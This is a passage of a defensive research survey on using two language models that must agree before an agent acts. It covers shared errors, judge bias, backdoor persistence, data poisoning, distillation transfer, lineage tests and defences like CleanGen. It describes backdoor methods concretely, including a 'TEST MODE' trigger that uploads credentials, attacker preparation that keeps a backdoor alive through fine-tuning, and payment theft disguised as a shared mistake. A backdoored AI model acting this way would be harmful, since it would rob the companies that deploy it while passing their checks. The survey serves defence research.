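Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, or some 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of them, all but about four. A Llama model that can read images matched a closely related text-only Llama model on 97% of shared errors. Kim and colleagues didn't establish why the Google and Writer models match so closely, and they know of no public statement that connects the two. Undisclosed common ancestry would explain the match, and it would matter for an agent that runs on both models because a backdoor can pass from a model to models derived from it.

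### Allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. Then average over all questions. If only the final answers are available, the observed agreement is simply the share of questions on which the models gave the same answer. The expected agreement is:

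expected = a × b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

a and b are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer, or their accuracies if only final answers are available, and k is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that they happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

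Suppose Model A gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and Model B gets 70. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.58. If they give the same answer to 74 questions, CAPA is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.38.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike even after adjusting for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The cause is unknown, and switching to a very different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

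CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, so it isn't quite what a company choosing a pair of models needs. The table shows two imaginary pairs with the accuracies used above.

| Outcome on 100 questions | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 65 | 70 |
| Only one right | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 6 | 16 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 9 | 4 |
| CAPA | 0.38 | 0.38 |

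An agreement check would stop 26 answers from each pair, but it would let through nine wrong answers from Pair X and four from Pair Y.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure this more directly. Among cases where at least one model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer in 9 of 35 (26%) for Pair X and 4 of 30 (13%) for Pair Y. They then correct for chance, using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are. This removes much of the problem with comparing models to random guessers.

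One study tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five runs per question. Its score for how often two models make the same mistake, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.14, where 0 is chance. The score was about the same for pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts had similar meanings and for pairs whose answers differed most in meaning. Shared text patterns, measured by how well two models' texts compress together, predicted the score better. It was 0.167 for the pairs that shared the most patterns and 0.086 for those that shared the fewest, so even very different models made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

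The uncorrected share varied widely between pairs of models. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, it was 47% for one pair and 2% for another, so a company can't learn much about its own pair from an average over hundreds of others.

### Newer models and other kinds of answer

Later studies are smaller and don't all agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 67% of the time, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But each comparison included only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and the result for the largest Claude model could have been chance.

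*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of the correlation between the models comes from surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen, which push everyone's errors in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while most of the other models had correlations of around 0.9 with one another. Claude and Gemini were also the two best models in that study, which doesn't fit the idea that better models make more similar mistakes. With only 62 tasks, however, their true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

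Correlated errors are not always identical. Two models that put the chance of an event at 80% and 90% are both badly wrong if it doesn't happen, but an exact comparison would still find a mismatch. Errors were also correlated but not always identical in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where 15 small models estimated quantities. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so averaging 30 estimates from different models was only as good as averaging about 1.65 independent ones. Such correlation would weaken a payment check much less if the check required both models to give the same amount to the penny.

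Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how often models make the same mistake. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that some of the pattern in 24 models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, although most of this effect came from one very small model. Tool calls have no answer letters. Account numbers and file paths in those calls have many possible wrong values, so two models should choose the same wrong one by chance less often than on a four-option question.

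### Agents that fail the same tasks

Tests on agent tasks are closer to real use, but they usually record only whether each model succeeded. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt 100 programming tasks five times each. The researchers work for Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers, and its engineers wrote the tasks. The two best models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 67.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 63.7%. Their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.42. Both scored below 60% on 20 tasks, and their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. This is encouraging for pairing them, though Toptal chose tasks that are hard for current models. Two programs that fail the same task can also have entirely different faults.

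Counting shared failures can make models seem more alike than they are. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models each solved 43 of 61 tasks, and all four failed the same ten. If every task were equally hard and the models failed independently, the expected number of tasks that all four failed would be less than one. But nine of those ten tasks were not solved by any of the twelve models in the study. Each of the four also failed nine tasks that some model could solve, and a typical pair shared three of these failures, compared with one or two expected by chance. Most of the overlap therefore came from tasks that were too hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

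In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed 31 of 157 robot-control tasks. At least one of nine other models solved 16 of those 31, and none solved the other 15. Nine of the 15 came from one test suite, and eight of those nine involved sitting down.

*Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication* (2026) reports that different models given the same task and tools often disagree about which tools are relevant. This disagreement limits shared mistakes but interrupts the agent more often.

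### When the second model only approves

Models are less reliable judges of models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model marks wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy.

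*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines the same weakness in code review. Three models judged fixes that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software issues. The judges were more likely to accept a faulty fix if a stronger agent had written it or if fewer other agents could solve the issue. Their acceptance rate for faulty fixes was 38 to 48 points higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that every other agent had solved. A second model that only approves changes may therefore be least useful on the hardest ones, and a capable backdoored model could exploit this by hiding its payload in a difficult change.

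### What shared mistakes reveal about backdoors

An attacker can exploit shared mistakes by choosing a payload that resembles one. Suppose both models occasionally miss duplicate invoices. A backdoor could make Model A pay every duplicate from the attacker's company, and whenever a clean Model B missed the duplicate too, the two proposals would match and the payment would go through. Shared mistakes therefore raise e, the chance that a clean second model proposes the payload anyway, but they hardly help an attacker who needs both models to propose an unfamiliar account number.

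Shared mistakes also make this kind of backdoor harder to notice. The log would show two models agreeing, as they do on thousands of legitimate payments. An auditor who later found the duplicate would see an error that both models were known to make. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes the general point that in a group of similar models "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

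These measurements don't show whether two models share a backdoor, since benchmark questions are unlikely to contain its trigger. Two models with no backdoor could give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong because they learned the same misconceptions from the web. Models that make quite different mistakes could still share a backdoor if their developers collected the same poisoned page. A low rate of shared mistakes is a reason to expect a lower e, but not evidence that a shared backdoor is unlikely.

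Near-total agreement, however, suggests that the models have a common ancestor. A company that finds a match like the 99.87% one should reject the pair. Ordinary levels of agreement don't rule out a common ancestor, because fine-tuning can change a model's mistakes while leaving a backdoor in place.

### Testing a pair on the company's own decisions

A company should first rule out pairs with a known common ancestor, because a shared backdoor is a larger risk than shared mistakes. It can then test the remaining candidates on its own past decisions:

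1. Collect past consequential decisions, such as payments, together with everything the agent could see at the time. Have someone establish the right action for each.
2. Give each candidate model the same material, using the same prompts, tools and settings as in real use but with no power to act. Run each case several times.
3. Convert the proposals to the standard form that the agreement check uses.
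4. For each pair, count the cases in which both models are right, only one is right, both are wrong in different ways, and both propose the same wrong action.

A wrong action would get past the check only if both models chose it, so people need to review the cases where the models agree as well as those where they differ. A company that reviewed only the disagreements would never find a shared mistake.

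Right-or-wrong statistics can point to the wrong pair. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), a method for choosing teams of models, uses one called Yule's Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

In the earlier table, Q is 0.86 for Pair X and 1.0 for Pair Y, so Pair Y looks worse even though it lets through fewer than half as many identical mistakes. The method compensates by also measuring how differently the models spread their probabilities over the options, but a company that can see only the final actions can count the matches instead.

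The number of cases needed depends on how rare shared mistakes are. Suppose each model gets 2% of decisions wrong, Model B is wrong in 30% of the cases where Model A is, and 60% of those shared errors are identical. Then 36 in every 10,000 decisions would be identical mistakes. If the errors were independent and matched a third of the time, about one in 10,000 would be. The table gives the rough number of past decisions needed in this example, at 95% confidence.

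| What the company wants to know | Past decisions needed |
|---|---|
| How often the check would stop an action, to within 3 points, if the true rate is about 5% | 200 |
| That identical mistakes occur in less than 1% of decisions | 300, with none found |
| That they occur in less than 0.1% of decisions | 3,000, with none found |
| Which of two partners makes fewer, if the true rates are 0.36% and 0.18% | 13,000 |
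| What share of shared errors are identical, to within 10 points | 17,000 |

A small company can therefore estimate how often a pair of models would interrupt its work, but probably not which of two good pairs makes fewer identical mistakes. Running each case more times doesn't solve this. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' tests, the choice of tasks caused two to ten times as much uncertainty as variation between runs.

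Choosing difficult cases helps more. If all the identical mistakes occur in the unusual 5% of invoices, such as those with a changed address or a partial refund, then testing about 650 unusual invoices would give about as much information as testing 13,000 chosen at random. The company would have to weight the results by how often such invoices arrive, and it might overlook some kinds of difficult case. It could also combine results from several kinds of decision, as the team-selection method does because estimates from a single task are noisy.

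The results apply only to the model versions and settings that the company tested, so it should repeat the test when a vendor replaces a model. They also don't cover deliberate attacks. Past invoices probably contain few or no hidden instructions, so the company would have to add such cases itself.

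## Experiments on how a backdoor could reach both models

A backdoor could reach both models through a shared base model, shared training data, or the use of one model's outputs to train the other. Experiments that trace a backdoor along these routes are the best evidence on how likely two models are to share one (s in the formula for harm). Most of these experiments trace the backdoor into one model at a time, so conclusions about a pair are partly inference.

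### Two models built on one base

Many developers start from another company's model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A company that paired Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 would have two vendors but only one base model. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. If a base model did have one, the pair's safety would depend on whether the backdoor survived each developer's own training.

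Early results suggested that a backdoor usually survives further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model write vulnerable code survived reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. In 2025, Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors in agents also survived training on clean data, even in a web-browsing agent whose clean data was the poisoned dataset with the malicious examples removed.

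*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026) found that further training weakened a backdoor much more. In its scenario, an attacker releases a backdoored coding model, and a developer then trains it on clean tasks. The trigger is a code comment containing "TEST MODE", and the payload uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test cases. After 3,000 updates on records of successful work, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks barely changed these figures, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%.

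An attacker can prevent much of this loss. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps that improve the model on the clean tasks, and a backdoor seems to last longer if it is strong at the start and those steps don't work against it. The researchers therefore trained the model further before release, using 1,200 clean records, to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with the fine-tuning they expected. Their attacker knew that the developer was building a coding agent, and on which harness, but never saw the developer's data. With this preparation, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success after the developer's fine-tuning was 74% instead of 20%. The figures for the smaller and larger models were 21% and 37%.

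The backdoored versions of the 30-billion-parameter model would probably have made a developer suspicious, because neither solved more than 6.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, while the clean original solved 33.7%. The smaller models were weak even without a backdoor, so these results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

Half of the planting examples were malicious in both studies, so the poisoning rate doesn't explain why Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service backdoor lasted so much better. Their clean training was lighter, with at most 5,000 short samples, only 70 of them from the airline tasks used for testing. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent took the malicious action at any point in a task, whereas the coding study gave the model one chance per test case.

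Other experiments fall between these two, and the kind of clean data seems to matter. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that activates on inputs of a certain length and makes the model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. Fine-tuning the model to sort news stories, an unrelated task, reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) planted harmless trigger-controlled behaviours. Most survived further training on general instructions, but some weakened after training on code. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports 99–100% survival for a trigger chosen to suit the model's ordinary tasks. Updating all of a small model's weights on new tasks cut this to 67%, but the model also got worse at its original task. Mixing the original clean data back in restored both the model's ability and the backdoor.

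Suppose two developers each fine-tune the same backdoored 7-billion-parameter coding model, and the backdoor then works on 20% of triggered inputs in each. Both models would propose the payload on 4% of triggered inputs if the backdoors fired independently, and on 20% if they fired on the same inputs. For the attacker who prepared the model, the corresponding range is 55% to 74%. None of these studies ran two such models side by side, but I would expect a result nearer the top of each range because both models would have inherited the same backdoor and would be reading the same input.

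### Two models trained on the same data

Two developers who each train a model from scratch can still collect the same poisoned web pages. Their corpora probably differ in size, so it matters whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to backdoor a model trained on a larger corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as they would be in normal development. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and a run of gibberish.

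Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to about one token in 600,000, yet the backdoor worked as well as it did in the smallest, where the poison was more than 20 times as concentrated. A large developer therefore gets little protection from the quantity of its clean data, and one set of poisoned pages could be enough to backdoor models from two developers of very different sizes.

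Differences in how developers filter web pages could help, but only if the attacker publishes too few pages to get enough past both filters. Suppose one developer keeps 40% of the attacker's pages and another keeps 10%. If the attacker publishes 1,000 pages, the first developer keeps 400 and the second keeps 100, so by this experiment's figures only the first model gets the backdoor. If the attacker publishes 3,000, both models get it. Filters would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who also got the text into a widely used source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

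Outputting gibberish is also a simpler payload than committing a theft. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's replies from English to German. Hu and colleagues' corpus did plant a working payload in agents, but only in one team's models.

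Neither group ran the same poisoned corpus through two developers' pretraining pipelines. Such a test would have to include each developer's filtering, removal of duplicate pages and later training, any of which might stop the backdoor in one model but not the other.

The closest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from outside contractors. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor took hold, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They repeated some of these experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service and found the same pattern. A contractor who sold the same poisoned examples to both companies could therefore probably have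 backdoored both models, even though the companies pretrained them separately.

### One model trained on another's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has a backdoor and encounters the trigger while generating them, some of those outputs will contain the payload. The student can pick this up without sharing the teacher's base model. In Boisvert and colleagues' web-browsing experiment, the teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion, so the two can't have started from the same weights.

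A backdoor with a rare trigger would seldom spread this way by accident. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a million training examples would include about one with the payload, far fewer than it took to backdoor Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents. An attacker would need to put the trigger on pages that the teacher often visits, or choose a common trigger, such as a folder name.

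But a student can also learn from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the payload. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't in a strict numerical format, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest and asked it for its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from badly behaved teachers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

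The effect depends heavily on whether the two models have a common origin. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in 2026, concludes that transfer occurs only when teacher and student have "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

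Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student and teacher started from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because the patterns in the numbers are specific to one model's weights.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) examines traits more relevant here than favourite animals, reporting that a backdoor and a tendency to cheat in an agent environment both transferred in this way. It describes these results as proof that such transfer can happen, and says that the transfer is sensitive to the exact set-up.

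Evidence of transfer between unrelated models is thin. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) found that preferences also spread through ordinary prose when the teacher paraphrased text on unrelated subjects, but it describes the evidence as limited to pairs of the same model, with mixed results for other pairs. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write short answers with a hidden fondness for a target such as the United Kingdom, and used two filters to remove every visible sign of it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) mentions weak transfer between model families in earlier work, perhaps because large models represent the world in similar ways. I would treat hidden transfer between models with different bases as a small risk.

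### Learning only what several teachers agree on

A developer can also use agreement while training the second model. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, July 2026) proposes collecting data for one task from several sources and fine-tuning a separate teacher model on each. The teachers then write new training examples together, one token at a time, and a fresh student model learns from those examples.

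The simplest version scores each possible next token by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then scales the scores up to total 100%. Suppose a poisoned teacher gives the first token of a payload 90% and a clean teacher gives it 1%. The token's score is 1%, but the poisoned teacher leaves only 10% for all other tokens, so the payload token still has a 9% chance after scaling. A second version compares each teacher with the base model and ignores any change that the teachers don't all make. If the base model also gave the token 1%, its chance stays at 1%.

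The researchers taught two teacher models to end every answer with a joke and to start it with an unwanted word, which was different for each teacher. The student model kept the joke in 94% of 320 answers and never used either word. When the unwanted behaviour was a preference for pandas or eagles, passed on through number sequences, the student kept 86% of the jokes, and its preference for the two animals rose only about half a percentage point. Simply pooling the teachers' data, as a developer who distils from several vendors might do, passed on more of the unwanted behaviour.

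The rule for agreement matters, as it does in voting among models. In one test, some of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice. When a change from the base model needed support from only three of the four, 1 of 80 answers was bad with one bad teacher, 13 (16%) with two and 36 (45%) with three. When a change needed support from all four, 2.5% to 5% of answers were bad, even with three bad teachers.

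These tests covered behaviour that appeared in ordinary answers, not behaviour set off by a rare trigger. All the teachers and the student started from the same base model, so a backdoor in that base would remain. Narang and colleagues warn that one attacker could pose as several sources, in which case the teachers would agree on the attacker's behaviour.

### Checking for undisclosed relatives

A vendor may not say which base model it used or whose outputs it trained on. Several tests can help determine this, but each checks for a particular kind of relationship between models.

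*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another using only the models' answers. The test gives a model and its possible parent random openings that could continue in many ways, and records how often their next tokens match. Any two models sometimes agree, so the test also measures how often the model matches unrelated models. If it matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every unrelated model, the test reports that one derives from the other. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones.

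If 20 of 100 possible partners secretly share Model A's base model, a test that detects 85% of them misses three, so about 4% of the partners it clears are still related to Model A. The largest models in the experiment had four billion parameters, and nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues say that heavy further training can conceal a model's parent, and that similar training data can make unrelated models look related.

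*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained independently by comparing their weights. A network's internal units can be reordered without changing its output, and two models that start from separate random weights end up with unrelated orders. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the two orders match. It identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models, including one pair in which the fine-tuned model had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent. A second version, built to resist deliberate reshuffling of the units, also gave the expected result on 141 unrelated pairs.

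This is the strongest result of the group, but a customer can't get the weights of most leading commercial models. Zhu and colleagues also define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. A pair could pass the test and still share a backdoor that came from the shared data or from the other model's outputs.

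Distillation needs its own test, and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one that compares grammatical habits, such as which short runs of nouns, verbs and adjectives a model tends to use. The paper examined twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On each of four sets of prompts, the test identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve, and it correctly cleared the two original models from before the distillation. If the test identifies no teacher, a candidate may still have supplied training data at an earlier stage. Because all twelve models had the same teacher, the test may do worse on models with other teachers.

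Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, report a preliminary test that detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tried it with only one teacher model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether one model was trained independently of another. The tests require the first developer's training data, so in practice the vendor would have to run them. None of these tests lets a customer determine whether two developers collected the same poisoned web page.

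### Which pairs are most likely to share a backdoor

The table ranks pairs from the most to the least likely to share a backdoor, assuming that Model A already has one.

| Pair | What experiments have found | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint, with light further training | Backdoors in agents kept over 90% of their success | That both models would act on the same input |
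| Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint, with heavy further training | Success fell to 7–20%, or 21–74% if the attacker had prepared for it | That two developers' training would weaken it about equally |
| A model and a student from the same base that learned from its outputs | Preferences and harmful tendencies transferred, as did a backdoor in one study | How often backdoors transfer in normal development |
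| Separate bases, with fine-tuning data from one supplier | The number of poisoned examples determined success on both Meta's and OpenAI's models | That this extends to agents' tool calls |
| Separate bases, where one model learned from the other's outputs | A teacher passed on visible malicious actions to a much smaller student, while hidden transfer mostly failed between families | That visible actions also pass between different developers' models |
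| Separate developers who collected some of the same web pages | 250 documents were enough at every model size, and one corpus backdoored three agents | That the poison would survive two developers' filters and later training |
| Separate developers, with separate data and no distillation | No direct test among these studies | That an attacker would have to compromise each developer separately |

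The order of the middle rows is a judgement and could change with the circumstances. For example, a web page that thousands of other sites copy may be more dangerous than a small amount of distillation. If the backdoor is in the base model that a teacher and student share, that pair belongs in one of the first two rows.

A company can often avoid the first three rows by asking vendors about their base models and running a lineage test. The last row is much harder to reach. For most companies, the best available pair will be models from two developers, with separate bases and no known distillation between them, but with training data that overlaps by an unknown amount.

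## Experiments that set a second model beside a backdoored one

A company can choose two models from separate developers with separate base models, but the pair only helps if the clean model stops the other's backdoored behavior. Researchers have tested this mostly on models that write text, with a second model checking each token. Far fewer studies have tested agents, and no one appears to have published a test of the full arrangement, in which two agents from separate training pipelines act only when they agree.

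### Replacing suspicious tokens

When its trigger appears, a backdoored model gives the tokens of its payload a very high probability. A model that never saw the poisoned data gives the same tokens a low one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, turned this gap into a defence called CleanGen. It runs the suspect model, called the target, beside a second model, called the reference:

1. The target writes the next four tokens.
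2. The reference reads them and calculates the probability it would have given each one.
3. Code divides the target's probability for each token by the reference's.
4. If a ratio reaches 20, the code discards that token and everything after it, and the reference chooses a token for that position.
5. The target continues from there.

Suppose a backdoored target is paying the paper supplier and has reached the account number. The target gives "773", the start of the attacker's number, a probability of 0.95. The reference, which has read the supplier's record, gives it 0.001. Because the ratio is 950, the reference's choice, "558", replaces "773", and the target must continue from the correct first digits.

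No probability can exceed 1, so a ratio can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less. CleanGen therefore never removes a token that the reference gives more than 5%. This keeps it from interfering much with ordinary writing, but a payload made of such tokens will get through.

Li, Xu and colleagues tried CleanGen on five backdoors that other researchers had planted in models with seven billion parameters.

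| Backdoor | What it makes the model do | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | Write with a sentiment the attacker chose | 35% | 2% |
| Code injection | Add a line that prints "pwned!" | 45% | 0% |
| AutoPoison | Favour a particular brand | 20% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor over several turns | Give harmful answers | 65% | 2% |
| Chat backdoor in one turn | Give harmful answers | 77% | 3% |

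Fine-tuning on clean data, the usual remedy, left four of the five backdoors working 12% to 76% of the time. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, stopped the code injection but cut the model's score on a chat test from 5.0 to 2.9. CleanGen never lowered that score by more than 0.04.

Running two models is not enough by itself to stop a backdoor. Another comparison used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model, in which a second model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The backdoored model was the large one, so it made the final decision on each token, and the one-turn chat backdoor still worked 74% of the time.

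CleanGen took 1.30 times as long per token as the target alone, on average, and between 1.19 and 1.50 times depending on the attack. The slowdown depends on how many tokens, k, the target writes before each check. In one round the target runs k times and the reference once, but the round is only useful up to the first replaced token. If each token has a chance q of being replaced, the expected number of runs per useful token is:

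(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

With q at 0.089, the value Li, Xu and colleagues measured, the predicted slowdown is 2.0 when k is 1, 1.43 when k is 4 and 2.2 when k is 20. The measured slowdowns were smaller, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, but k = 4 gave the smallest slowdown in both cases.

### When the reference has a backdoor too

CleanGen's reference model can have a backdoor of its own, as long as the same attacker hasn't compromised both models. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this with reference models that had a different backdoor from the target's, and the target's backdoor worked at most 5% of the time.

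That test measured only the target's backdoor. If the reference's trigger appeared, the reference could give the target's normal tokens very low probabilities, and CleanGen would replace them with the reference's payload. An agreement check doesn't have this weakness, because neither model can act without the other's agreement. CleanGen never has to pause for a person's decision, but the company has to trust the reference to write part of the output.

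The reference must also use the target's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, because the method compares the two models' probabilities for the same token. Models from different vendors usually have different tokenizers, so the reference tends to come from the target's own family. Li, Xu and colleagues built their reference from Meta's Llama models, and their backdoored targets, Alpaca and Vicuna, were fine-tuned versions of Llama. The shared origin did no harm in their tests because the attackers had poisoned only the fine-tuning data, but a backdoor in the Llama weights could have reached both models.

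### Later tests of CleanGen

CleanGen has worked well in some later tests. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), it cut the success rates of three backdoors in a Llama 2 model from 90–99.6% to zero. The emotional style of a message activated one of these backdoors. According to the study, this result applies only when the defender has a trusted reference model suited to the same task and can see token probabilities. Many commercial services reveal few or no token probabilities.

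*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, that CleanGen failed to effectively mitigate a backdoor that survives when a user merges the poisoned model's weights with those of other models.

Because of the 5% limit, CleanGen may also be weak when a model has only a few possible answers, such as approving or rejecting a payment. A reference model that is even slightly unsure may give the wrong answer a probability above 5%, and CleanGen would then let a backdoored model approve a payment it should reject.

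Results conflict on backdoors that slant a model's opinions. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that CleanGen brought a model's views closer to those of the original than CROW did, and attributed the difference to CleanGen's reference model, since CROW doesn't use a second model. But CleanGen did poorly in *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which used natural-sounding triggers to produce biased recommendations and false statements. A biased recommendation can take many forms, and none of its individual words need look unlikely.

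A reference model can also be used before training, when it needs to run only once. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer each example in a fine-tuning dataset and flagged the example if any sentence of the supplied answer shared little wording with the small model's answer. They then grouped the flagged answers by vocabulary. Poisoned answers clustered tightly because they shared a payload, while clean but unusual answers were scattered.

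On two translation datasets, this filter found 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged almost no clean ones. A model trained on the remaining data never produced the payload, while one trained without the filter produced it 80% to 92% of the time. The reference model needed less than a tenth as many parameters as the trained model. However, the payload was a conspicuous sentence, "Get out of my way!", and a customer who buys a finished model has no training data to filter.

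### One model and two versions of the request

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a defence for hardware code that gets a second opinion without a second capable model. Companies use language models to write Verilog, a language that describes circuits, and a malicious circuit can't be patched once the chip is made. They assume that attackers will hide triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit does, such as "security" in "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter", because a trigger in the part of the specification that describes the circuit's function could make the circuit fail engineers' tests.

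A small model trained to shorten requests reduces the user's request to a brief phrase, such as "8-bit synchronous counter". The code-writing model then calculates its next-token probabilities from the full request and again from the short one. If the two sets of probabilities differ sharply, the method gives more weight to the set from the short request. Across three code models and three backdoors, attack success fell from an average of 89% to 2.2% on one benchmark and 1.4% on another, while code quality held steady or improved.

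An attacker who knew about the defence could get around it by using a rare combination of real requirements as the trigger, which the shortening would not remove. Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker can't be sure a customer will ever ask for that combination. This is less reassuring for invoices, because the attacker often sends them and can choose details such as the amount.

### Ranking finished programs

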